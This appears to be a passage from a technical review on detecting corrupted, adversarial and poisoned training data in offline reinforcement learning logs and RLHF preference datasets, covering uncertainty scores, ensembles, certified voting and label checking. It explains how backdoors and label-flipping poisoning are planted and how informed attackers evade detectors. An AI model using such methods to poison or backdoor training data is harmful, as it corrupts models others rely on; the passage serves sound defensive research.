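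The tests on value functions described so far only compare corrupted data with clean data. In the TRACER paper, Yang and colleagues measured entropy under both random and adversarial corruption, but each log contained only one kind, so they didn't test whether entropy could distinguish the two in the same log. They also didn't design the attacks to keep entropy low, so the results don't show how well entropy would detect an attacker who tried to evade it.

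### Why adversarial changes might score higher

Random noise moves a record in an arbitrary direction, and many directions hardly affect the model. An adversarial optimiser searches for the directions that affect it most. These may well be directions that the data constrain poorly, where a small change produces a large error and separately trained critics disagree.

The closest evidence comes from image classifiers, in a rather different setting. The attacker leaves the training data clean and changes an image that a trained network is about to classify. These tests are therefore relevant mainly to false states scored by critics that did not train on them. They provide little evidence about false rewards and none about memorised records.

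Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, compared adversarial images directly with noisy ones. For each attack, they made noisy images with changes of the same average size, or with the same number of altered pixels. They measured uncertainty by the variance of 50 predictions with dropout switched on. They also estimated how densely the training images of the predicted class surround an image in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, the results were:

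| Attack | Higher uncertainty than matched noise | Lower density than matched noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 68% | 70% |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the first wrong answer | 83% | 77% |
| Basic iterative, continued past that point | 4% | 99% |
| Saliency map | 87% | 90% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 88% | 90% |

Adversarial images usually produced higher uncertainty than random noise of the same size, which supports the idea that optimised changes leave a trace. But the result almost completely reversed for one attack variant, which kept changing the image for a fixed number of steps, well past the point where the network typically first gave a wrong answer.

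A detector that combined uncertainty and density reached an AUROC of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. These figures are less relevant here than the table because the negative examples included clean images as well as noisy ones. The detector was also trained on labelled examples of the attacks, which someone checking a suspicious log would not have.

Random noise and adversarial changes of the same size can have different effects. The CIFAR-10 network classified 79 per cent of noisy images correctly, but at most 7 per cent of the adversarial ones. The higher uncertainty on adversarial images may therefore come from crossing the boundary between two classes, and random noise that happened to cross it might score just as high. In that case the score would help identify harmful changes, but would not show whether they were deliberate.

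### Why they might score lower

Smith and Gal (2018) explain in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* why an attack can reduce a classifier's uncertainty. An attack is typically designed to make a wrong class as probable as possible. Concentrating the probability on one class lowers the entropy, so a successful attack can leave the classifier more confident than it was about the original image.

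They tested this on photographs of cats and dogs, with both clean and noisy images as negative examples. The AUROCs for the weaker version of each attack, using a network with dropout, were:

| Attack | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient | 0.43 | 0.56 |

An AUROC of 0.07 means that the adversarial image had the lower entropy in 93 per cent of pairs. Reversing the ranking would detect that attack very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it would give only 0.57 for the fast gradient attack and would miss corruption that raises entropy. The defender would have to know the attack in advance to choose the right direction. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), by contrast, found that entropy did help to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones.

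Mutual information did better because it excludes uncertainty from ambiguous images. But in a classifier, it cannot exceed the entropy of the pooled prediction. If that prediction is 99 per cent "dog", the entropy is 0.056, so mutual information is at most 0.056 out of a possible 0.69. An attacker who makes the pooled prediction confident enough therefore evades detection by both measures.

This limit does not apply to return distributions, because the entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative. Suppose five critics each predict returns spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, and none of the intervals overlap. The pooled entropy is −0.69 and the critics' average entropy is −2.30, so the mutual information is 1.61, the maximum for five critics. An attack that narrows every critic's distribution could evade TRACER's score and still produce high mutual information if the critics disagree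 about the mean.

An attacker who can edit a log can also keep the score low by choosing states and actions that are common in the data, keeping rewards within the usual range, and making the false records agree with each other. In the earlier Bayesian example, a false reward at the common pair had a much lower posterior variance than one at the rare pair. But hiding corruption this way requires more tampering, because the attacker would need 50 false records at the common pair to do as much damage as one at the rare pair.

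### Low-entropy backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants through the training data. The learned policy behaves normally until a pattern called the trigger appears in the state, then takes the attacker's preferred action. In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) credit Kiourti and colleagues (2020) with showing that effective backdoors are possible in reinforcement learning.

Backdoors are hard to detect with entropy scores because the planted records must be consistent for the policy to learn the rule. Suppose an action's returns are normally spread evenly from 0 to 100, and 200 planted records pair the trigger with that action and returns between 99 and 100. A critic that learns both patterns gives the ordinary records an entropy of 4.6 and the planted ones an entropy of 0. TRACER would then give the planted records more weight than the ordinary ones.

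Ensemble disagreement probably does no better, because repeating the planted records teaches the model the rule and also makes the records look well supported. With a noise variance of 1, the Bayesian model's posterior variance is 0.5 for a single planted record but 0.005 for 200 of them.

Some detectors treat low entropy as the warning sign instead. STRIP, which looks for triggers in the inputs to image classifiers, blends other images into an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The prediction should normally vary as the image changes, but a trigger tends to hold it constant. A similar method for logs could check records with unusually low entropy as well as those with high entropy. It would also flag many correct records, since many actions have fully predictable outcomes.

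Testing records as a group may work better. None of the 200 planted returns is suspicious alone, because ordinary returns also reach 99 or 100. But the planted returns average 99.5, about 24 standard errors above the expected 50. Choosing which records to group is hard, because the defender doesn't know the trigger, and a real feature of the state could also predict success well.

### Attackers who know the detector

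A detector may work only because the attacker did not account for it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors of adversarial images, including the dropout and density measures of Feinman and colleagues. They considered three kinds of attacker: those unaware of the detector, those who know its type but not its exact parameters, and those who know everything about it.

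Dropout uncertainty resisted attacks better than any other method. It caught 75 per cent of attacks designed without knowledge of the detector on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. But when Carlini and Wagner designed an attack with full knowledge of the detector, their attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Evading the detector raised the average change to an MNIST image from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10, the required change was about five times as large as without the detector, though still invisible.

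Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the network on different data and developed the attack against it, and 90 per cent of the resulting images also fooled the original. Allowing changes 15 per cent larger than in the full-knowledge attack raised the success rate to 98 per cent.

The density measure shows how much a result can depend on the attack. Feinman and colleagues found that 70 to 99 per cent of their adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a lower density than the originals. With Carlini and Wagner's attack and network, 80 per cent of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. Low density was therefore specific to certain attacks on certain networks.

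Corrupting training data gives the attacker an extra advantage because the detector learns from the corrupted log. The usual argument for filtering is that a false record must look unusual to change the model much. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) says that stronger attacks easily break this assumption.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested whether removing the most anomalous examples before training protects linear classifiers from poisoned data. They added poisoned examples amounting to 3 per cent of the clean training data and tested five detectors, based on distances between examples, training loss and similar measures. Attacks designed to evade the detectors raised test error from 3 to 24 per cent on a spam email dataset and from 12 to 29 per cent on a film review dataset. Existing attacks that did not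 take the defences into account were ineffective.

These attacks worked because the false examples were coordinated. A small group of similar points can look normal to a detector that measures the distance to the nearest neighbours, because each point is close to the others. The false examples also may not have a high loss once the model has trained on them, so removing the examples with the largest errors does not reliably remove the attack. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors are well suited to independent errors, such as those from natural noise, but that a defence against attackers has to account for coordination.

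The attacker was unusually well informed, with access to the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. The defences were also fully automatic, and a person might have recognised some of the false examples. But 3 per cent is only a tenth of the share that the RIQL protocol corrupts. The size of the effect may not carry over to value functions, which differ from linear classifiers in many ways, but its cause probably does, because disagreement, entropy and residuals all become less informative when false records are consistent with each other.

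### Evidence of intent

A score computed from the log alone cannot establish intent, because an accident and an attack can leave the same record. If a software fault and an attacker each reverse the sign of the same reward, the two logs are identical, and so are any scores computed from them.

A score can only shift the odds that a corrupted record is adversarial rather than random. Suppose a threshold flags 60 per cent of adversarial records and 20 per cent of randomly corrupted ones. A flag then triples those odds. If the log contains one adversarial record for every 100 randomly corrupted ones, a flagged corrupted record still has only about a 3 per cent chance of being adversarial. Other kinds of evidence can shift the odds further.

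Random errors should push values up about as often as down, so reviewers who check 100 false rewards against the original charts should find about 50 that are too low, give or take 5. Finding 80 would be very hard to explain by chance. A miscalibrated instrument could produce the same imbalance, however, so it also matters whether the errors change the policy's choice. A faulty instrument affects all actions alike, but an attacker gains little by lowering the value of an action that the policy would never take.

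The expected sign of the residual depends on which element is corrupted. In the RIQL protocol, adversarial next states lower the target, so the residual relative to a clean critic tends to be negative. Adversarial states and actions tend to make it positive. An attack on the state replaces the original with one that the critic values less but leaves the target unchanged. If the original value and the target are both 100 and the critic values the false state at 70, the residual is +30. A critic trained on this record learns that a poor state leads to good results. Averaging the residuals over all four elements could therefore hide a consistent attack.

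If 1 per cent of the records in a log are false and the errors are independent, a clerk who entered 1,000 records should have about 10 false ones, give or take 3. A count of 80 would be very unlikely. The same reasoning applies to clusters by date, device or type of case. Clustering is strong evidence against independent noise but weak evidence of an attack, because a badly designed form or a broken sensor can also concentrate errors in the records from one clerk or device.

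**Provenance.** Records of where the data came from can distinguish causes that look the same in the log. If last month's backup has the correct dose and the current log has a false one, the dose changed after entry, and an edit history may show when and which account changed it. If the paper chart has the same false dose, the error arose before entry, so tampering with the database did not cause it. An uncertainty score can help reviewers choose which records to check, but they need the charts and edit history to determine the cause.

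### Voting instead of detecting

Another response is to limit the effect of any small set of false records, without identifying them or determining who made them. Ye and colleagues use uncertainty weights to bound the influence of each record. COPA, by Wu and colleagues, instead confines each false episode to a small part of the training process.

COPA assigns every episode to one of u separate parts of the log. The assignment depends only on the episode, so changing one episode cannot move another to a different part. COPA trains an independent policy on each part, and the policies vote on the action in every state. By contrast, an ordinary Q-ensemble trains every critic on the whole log, including any false records.

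Wu and colleagues measure an attack by its poisoning size K. Adding or removing an episode counts as 1, and replacing one counts as 2, because the old episode disappears from one part and the new one may land in another. An attack of size K can therefore change at most K policies. Each changed policy can take one vote from the leading action and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by 2. The chosen action cannot change if

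margin between the top two actions > 2K

Suppose 50 policies vote, with 34 for braking, 12 for accelerating and 4 for steering. The margin is 22, so braking will still win after any attack of size 10, which means five replaced episodes, because the vote would be 24 to 22 at worst. This holds however the attacker chooses the false episodes, even if they know the whole method. In practice, the log at hand may already be corrupted. If that corruption is of size 10 or less, the clean log is within size 10 of the corrupted one and would have produced the same action.

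The attacker may aim at a few critical states where the votes are close. COPA can protect these by adding up the votes over several recent states, on the assumption that good actions rarely change between consecutive states. Suppose an action leads by only 2 votes in the current state, which is too few to guarantee anything, but led by 22 in each of the previous four. The combined margin is 90. Each changed policy can now shift five votes, one in each state, and narrow the margin by 10, so the action is safe up to size 8. However, counting old votes slows the response to sudden changes, so the policy may keep accelerating when a pedestrian steps out. Another version chooses how many past states to count at each step.

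COPA can also certify a lower bound on the total reward. It works out which actions an attack of a given size could cause in each state, then searches for the lowest total reward they could produce. With simple voting, this bound is exact. When votes are added over a fixed number of states, computing the exact bound is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient method is known, so Wu and colleagues use a faster calculation whose bound is valid but may be lower than necessary. In tests with three offline learning algorithms in three environments, adding votes over time could improve the guarantees considerably, though results varied by algorithm and environment.

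The main drawback is that each policy learns from little data. With 1,000 episodes split into 50 parts, each policy sees only 20 episodes and may never see a rare but important event. Using fewer parts gives each policy more data but weakens the guarantee, since the margin can't exceed the number of policies. Even when all 50 policies agree, the guarantee covers a corruption size of at most 24, or 12 replaced episodes, which is 1.2 per cent of this log. It also ensures only that the action is the same one the clean log would have produced, which may be a poor one.

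Voting therefore suits logs with a few thoroughly false episodes, not logs with errors scattered throughout. When 30 per cent of transitions are corrupted, as in the RIQL protocol, even a ten-step episode has less than a 3 per cent chance of having no corrupted transitions, so nearly every episode would count against the limit. COPA also requires a fixed set of discrete actions, but the simulated robots in that protocol have continuous ones. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the research on such guarantees.

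How the data is split into parts could limit the effect of a faulty source. If one hospital ward supplied 5 per cent of the episodes and all of them were wrong, random assignment would spread the errors over nearly every part. Keeping each ward's episodes together in one part would confine the errors to one policy, provided that nobody could forge the ward's name. However, because wards treat different patients, the policies would then differ more even without corruption, and the narrower margins would weaken the guarantee.

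### A fair three-way test

Testing whether a score separates adversarial from random corruption requires a log that contains clean, randomly corrupted and adversarially corrupted records. A tester could randomly split a trusted log into three groups, leave one clean, add random noise to the second and adversarial corruption to the third, then train the critics on the whole log and score every record. Repeating this twice with the treatments rotated would give every record each treatment once, so differences in score between the treatments, taken over all three runs, could not come from some records being rarer than others.

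The random and adversarial changes must also match in size, which the RIQL protocol does not ensure. It limits both kinds of change to one standard deviation per reading in the states, but uniform noise typically reaches only 58 per cent of that limit, while an optimised change may reach it in every reading. For a state with 11 readings, the overall distance from the original is about 1.9 standard deviations for random noise and up to 3.3 for an adversarial change. A score that only measured this distance could therefore separate the two groups without detecting anything specific to adversarial changes. The rewards differ even more, since random ones can be as large as 30 and adversarial ones only reverse the sign of the original.

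One solution is to create the adversarial change first, then make a random change that moves each reading by the same amount but in a random direction. If the adversarial change moves three readings by 0.9, −0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations, the random change moves them by 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0, each up or down at random. With 11 readings, there are 2,048 combinations of signs, so the two changes will rarely match.

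When the same procedure is applied to a single reward, half of the random records are identical to the adversarial ones. For example, changing a reward from 3 to −3 shifts it by 6, so the matched random version is −3 or 9 with equal probability. If every correct reward is 3 and the records are otherwise alike, no score can separate adversarial from random corruption with an AUROC above 0.75, because half of the comparisons are between identical records, where it can do no better than chance.

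A second group of random changes should match the attack in harm instead of size. The tester could draw many random changes and keep those that shift a clean critic's estimate about as much as the attack does, even if they are larger. If a score separates the attack from noise of equal size but not from noise of equal harm, it is probably responding to the harm.

The tester should report the three AUROCs separately for each corrupted element. Carlini and Wagner also recommend reporting the share of attacks detected at a 1 per cent false alarm rate, because a single accuracy figure can be high even when the detector is useless.

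In the last stage, the attacker has full knowledge of the score and the same limit on size, and tries to create records that do harm while scoring low. One failed attempt would prove little, since Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed against dropout uncertainty failed, with 60 per cent of its images still detected, but their second succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The tester should also measure how much harm the undetected records do. If an attack lowers the policy's return by 20 points when it ignores the detector but by only 4 when it has to avoid detection, the detector has prevented most of the damage, even if its AUROC against the informed attacker is no better than chance.

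## Flagging bad labels in human preference data

The logs discussed so far contain numerical rewards. To train chatbots, developers often collect comparisons instead, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a function that gives any answer a score. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, so wrong labels can affect its behaviour much as wrong rewards would.

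### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The model gives each answer a probability of 50 per cent when their scores are equal. An answer that leads by 1 gets 73 per cent, and one that leads by 2.2 gets 90 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person marked, so training raises that answer's score relative to the other one.

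A reward model scores the whole answer at once and learns directly from the label, whereas a Q-function learns from targets built from later states. A false label therefore cannot spread through targets in a reward model, but it can still affect the scores of similar answers.

A preference label has only two possible values, so a range check cannot find a false one. Random clicks are right half the time, so an annotator who clicks at random on 10 per cent of clear pairs will mislabel only about 5 per cent of those pairs.

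### Ambiguous, careless and reversed labels

A pair is ambiguous if the two answers are about equally good, or if reasonable people want different things from them. An annotator can then honestly choose either answer. A label is careless if the annotator makes a mistake on a pair where most people would agree, for example because they did not read both answers. A label is deliberately reversed if the annotator knows which answer is better and marks the other.

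Asking more people helps identify ambiguous pairs. Five new annotators might split three to two on an ambiguous pair, but nearly all of them would reject a careless or reversed label on a clear one. As with false rewards, telling careless labels from deliberately wrong ones requires looking at many labels together.

Agreement between annotators is often low. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that Anthropic researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63 per cent of pairs and OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on about 73 per cent. Ambiguity and carelessness both lower these figures.

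Simulated annotators can separate the causes of bad labels. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) models five imperfections, including random choice, mistakes and judging a sequence mainly by its ending, but it applies all five to every comparison. A test of a detector should also apply them one at a time.

### Why entropy ranks the wrong pairs first

Suppose a reward model gives answer A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred in one pair and a 90 per cent chance in another:

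| Pair and label | Chance of A | Marked answer | Entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, honest label | 50% | A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Clear, honest label | 90% | A | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Clear, reversed label | 90% | B | 0.33 | 2.30 |

The entropy depends only on the model's probability, not on the label, so it ranks the honest label on the ambiguous pair as most suspicious and cannot distinguish between the other two labels. The loss ranks the reversed label as most suspicious because it measures how strongly the model's prediction contradicts the label.

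Reversed labels in the training data can raise the entropy for correctly labelled pairs as well as mislabelled ones. If someone reverses 30 per cent of the labels on pairs like the clear one, a well-fitted model will give A a 66 per cent chance. The entropy is then 0.64 for all of these pairs, while the loss is 0.42 for a label of A and 1.08 for a label of B. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) reports that its model's uncertainty reflected reversed labels in the training data, whereas two baseline methods had difficulty detecting them. Such uncertainty may indicate that a dataset is noisy without showing which labels are wrong.

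A high loss doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Suppose 90 per cent of people prefer A to B, and 5 per cent of all labels are reversed at random. Honest choices of B then make up 9.5 per cent of the labels and reversed choices of A make up 4.5 per cent, so only about a third of the labels for B are false. If 99 per cent of people prefer A, that share rises to 84 per cent.

*RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it as a training weight. It gave a weight of 0.037 to one label in UltraFeedback, a dataset annotated by a language model. The prompt asked for a single number, but the answer labeled as preferred continued with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions.

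### Ten reward models on one dataset

Wang and colleagues used an ensemble to look for wrong labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained ten reward models from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the same data in different orders. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's score, then took the mean and standard deviation of the difference over the ten models. For about 25 per cent of the training pairs, the mean was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher.

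To check the ranking, they sorted the validation pairs by their mean, divided them into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to label them:

| Mean score difference | GPT-4 agrees with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16% |
| Near zero | 54% |
| Highest 500 pairs | 96% |

The mean separated doubtful labels from reliable ones well, judging by agreement with GPT-4. Reversing every label in the group with the lowest means would raise agreement to about 84 per cent, but reversing the labels with means near zero would lower it to 46 per cent. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and may share some biases with the reward models, such as a bias toward long answers.

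Ensemble disagreement would have been a poor substitute. The standard deviation was higher at both ends of the ranking than in the middle, so it rose for the most reliable labels as well as the most doubtful ones. Three of the published examples show the problem. The last two columns here follow from the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation of differences | Standard deviation of probabilities | Loss |
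|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on studying, probably wrong label | −5.86 | 0.75 | about 0.003 | 5.9 |
| Two questions about a running plan, ambiguous | 0.003 | 0.22 | about 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Refusal to give a singer's address, correct label | 9.16 | 0.99 | below 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Only ranking by loss would put the probably wrong label first. Ranking by disagreement about scores would put the correct label first, and ranking by disagreement about probabilities would put the ambiguous pair first.

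Wang and colleagues then sorted the data by the mean and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, those trained on the next two were right about half the time, and the rest did much better. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths improved the models trained on them, so deleting those pairs would have discarded useful information. When the training data contained only pairs with strong preferences and no apparent errors, accuracy did not fall as training continued.

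They also tried label smoothing, which treats each doubtful label as right with probability 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the answer labelled as better a 90 per cent chance of being so. Pushing the scores further apart to memorise the label does not lower the loss.

Ordinary reward models scored higher than the corrected ones on the original validation set, but that set also contains wrong labels. The corrected models were more stable and did better overall on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled. According to GPT-4, chatbots trained with the corrected models also gave clearly better answers to harmful prompts, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

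### Models that err together

Ten models with the same pretraining and the same data make correlated errors, so they agree much more closely than their accuracy justifies. Suppose each model's error on a pair has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation across the models is then only about √0.1, or 0.32, but the typical error of their average is √(0.9 + 0.1/10), or 0.95.

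In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensemble disagreement was only weakly correlated with actual error, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They fine-tuned reward models for text summaries from one pretrained language model, giving each a new random final layer and a different random half of the data. They drew the labels from another trained model so that they would know the true probabilities. They suspected that the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

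Pretraining ensemble members separately helps but does not solve the problem. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, but members of the more robust ensembles still shared some errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined evaluators from four different base models, but after long training, the scores of the model they judged kept rising while its accuracy on maths problems fell. Both papers studied chatbot training rather than label checking, but the same weakness could affect label checking too. If every reward model favours long answers, the whole ensemble may contradict a correct label that favours a short one.

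Disagreement is still useful for deciding how far to trust an ensemble that contradicts a label. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five models on separate sets of prompts and tested them on new ones, with labels from a simulated judge. The ensemble was right on 92.0 per cent of the tenth of pairs with the lowest disagreement, but on only 59.4 per cent of the tenth with the highest. If wrong labels occur independently of the ensemble's own errors, the share of contradicted labels that are actually wrong would be:

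| Ensemble disagreement | If 5% of labels are wrong | If 25% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 38% | 79% |
| Highest tenth | 7% | 33% |

The choice of starting model is also worth testing, because *RewardUQ* (2026) found that model size and initialisation had the largest effect on the accuracy and calibration of uncertainty-aware reward models.

### Finding planted biases

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested detectors on labels they had deliberately reversed. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second dataset, they reversed 4.17 per cent to favour sycophantic answers, which flatter the user or agree too readily.

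The method estimates how much the loss on a small trusted set would rise if a training pair had slightly more weight. Pairs that would raise this loss are suspicious. Its AUROC was 0.80 for detecting length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scores tested, which included entropy and the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded label.

Memorisation probably explains the weak result for the recorded label's probability, as with critics, since Min and colleagues trained one reward model for four passes over the data and the planted biases were consistent. They didn't test an ensemble of held-out models, which might have done better.

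The trusted set has to suit the bias. To find length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better answer was also the shorter one, and an unselected validation set worked less well. Just 50 trusted pairs were enough, but using pairs from a different dataset lowered the AUROC to 0.62. Asking GPT-4o which answer was more helpful was a strong baseline for length bias, with recall only 5.3 per cent lower at the same false alarm rate.

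They also applied the method to the original labels, and people checked the 100 most suspicious pairs and 100 random ones:

| Pairs | Wrong label | Correct label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The method found wrong labels at 3.6 times the rate of random sampling, which makes it useful for choosing which labels to inspect. Reversing all 100 flagged labels without inspection would correct 47 but make 38 correct ones wrong.

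The random sample also suggests that automatic methods flag too many labels. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Cleanlab, a confident-learning package, to five datasets. It flagged 39 per cent of HH-RLHF and 48 per cent of SHP, another human-labelled dataset, but only 6 per cent of UltraFeedback, 4 per cent of HelpSteer and 1 per cent of PKU-SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues' ensemble contradicted about 25 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, while the human check found that 13 per cent of the labels in its helpfulness part were wrong. Many of the flagged labels are probably honest choices on ambiguous pairs.

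### Poisoned preferences

*SAFER* (2025) notes that most studies of deliberately poisoned preferences demonstrate a vulnerability but do not systematically test ways to find the false data. It cites Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the pairs could plant a backdoor in a language model trained directly on preferences. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker may have to add many false pairs to mislead the training. The two results may be compatible, because a backdoor only has to change behaviour in rare cases.

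Attacks on a single topic are especially hard to detect from the labels' loss. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes how a reward model trained on reversed labels for one topic learns the false preferences there. As with rarely logged actions, a small share of the data can form a local majority. For example, 850 reversed labels are only 0.5 per cent of a dataset of 170,000 pairs, but they are a majority on a topic with 1,500 pairs. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) says that existing defences were of limited help in earlier experiments, even without considering attackers who design their labels to evade a particular detector.

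In this case, inspecting a few pairs from every topic would help more than inspecting only the pairs with the highest loss. If 850 of a topic's 1,500 labels are false, a random sample of 20 should contain about 11 false ones.

### Keeping honest disagreement

Researchers disagree about whether to remove ambiguous pairs. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) supports removing them. In its simulations, reward models led to worse choices when more of the pairs had a true preference probability between 40 and 60 per cent.

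*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead treats disagreement between people as information to preserve. It trains eight reward models so that the share of models favouring an answer matches the share of people who prefer it. This ensemble matched people's votes better than any single model that always picks one answer could. If 60 per cent of people prefer brief answers and 40 per cent prefer detailed ones, removing every label against the majority would make the preference for brief answers look unanimous. Filtering is easier to justify when people disagree because two answers are nearly identical than when they disagree because their values differ.

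Bayesian reward models can allow for ambiguity and mistakes without removing any pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses one random variable for ambiguity in the preferences and another for uncertainty about the model's final layer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) assumes a fixed noise level, roughly a 7 per cent chance that an annotator marked the wrong answer. A fixed level limits the influence of mistakes but does not identify them, and it may fit real annotators poorly. Pan and colleagues argue that the chance of a wrong label depends on the pair, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement.
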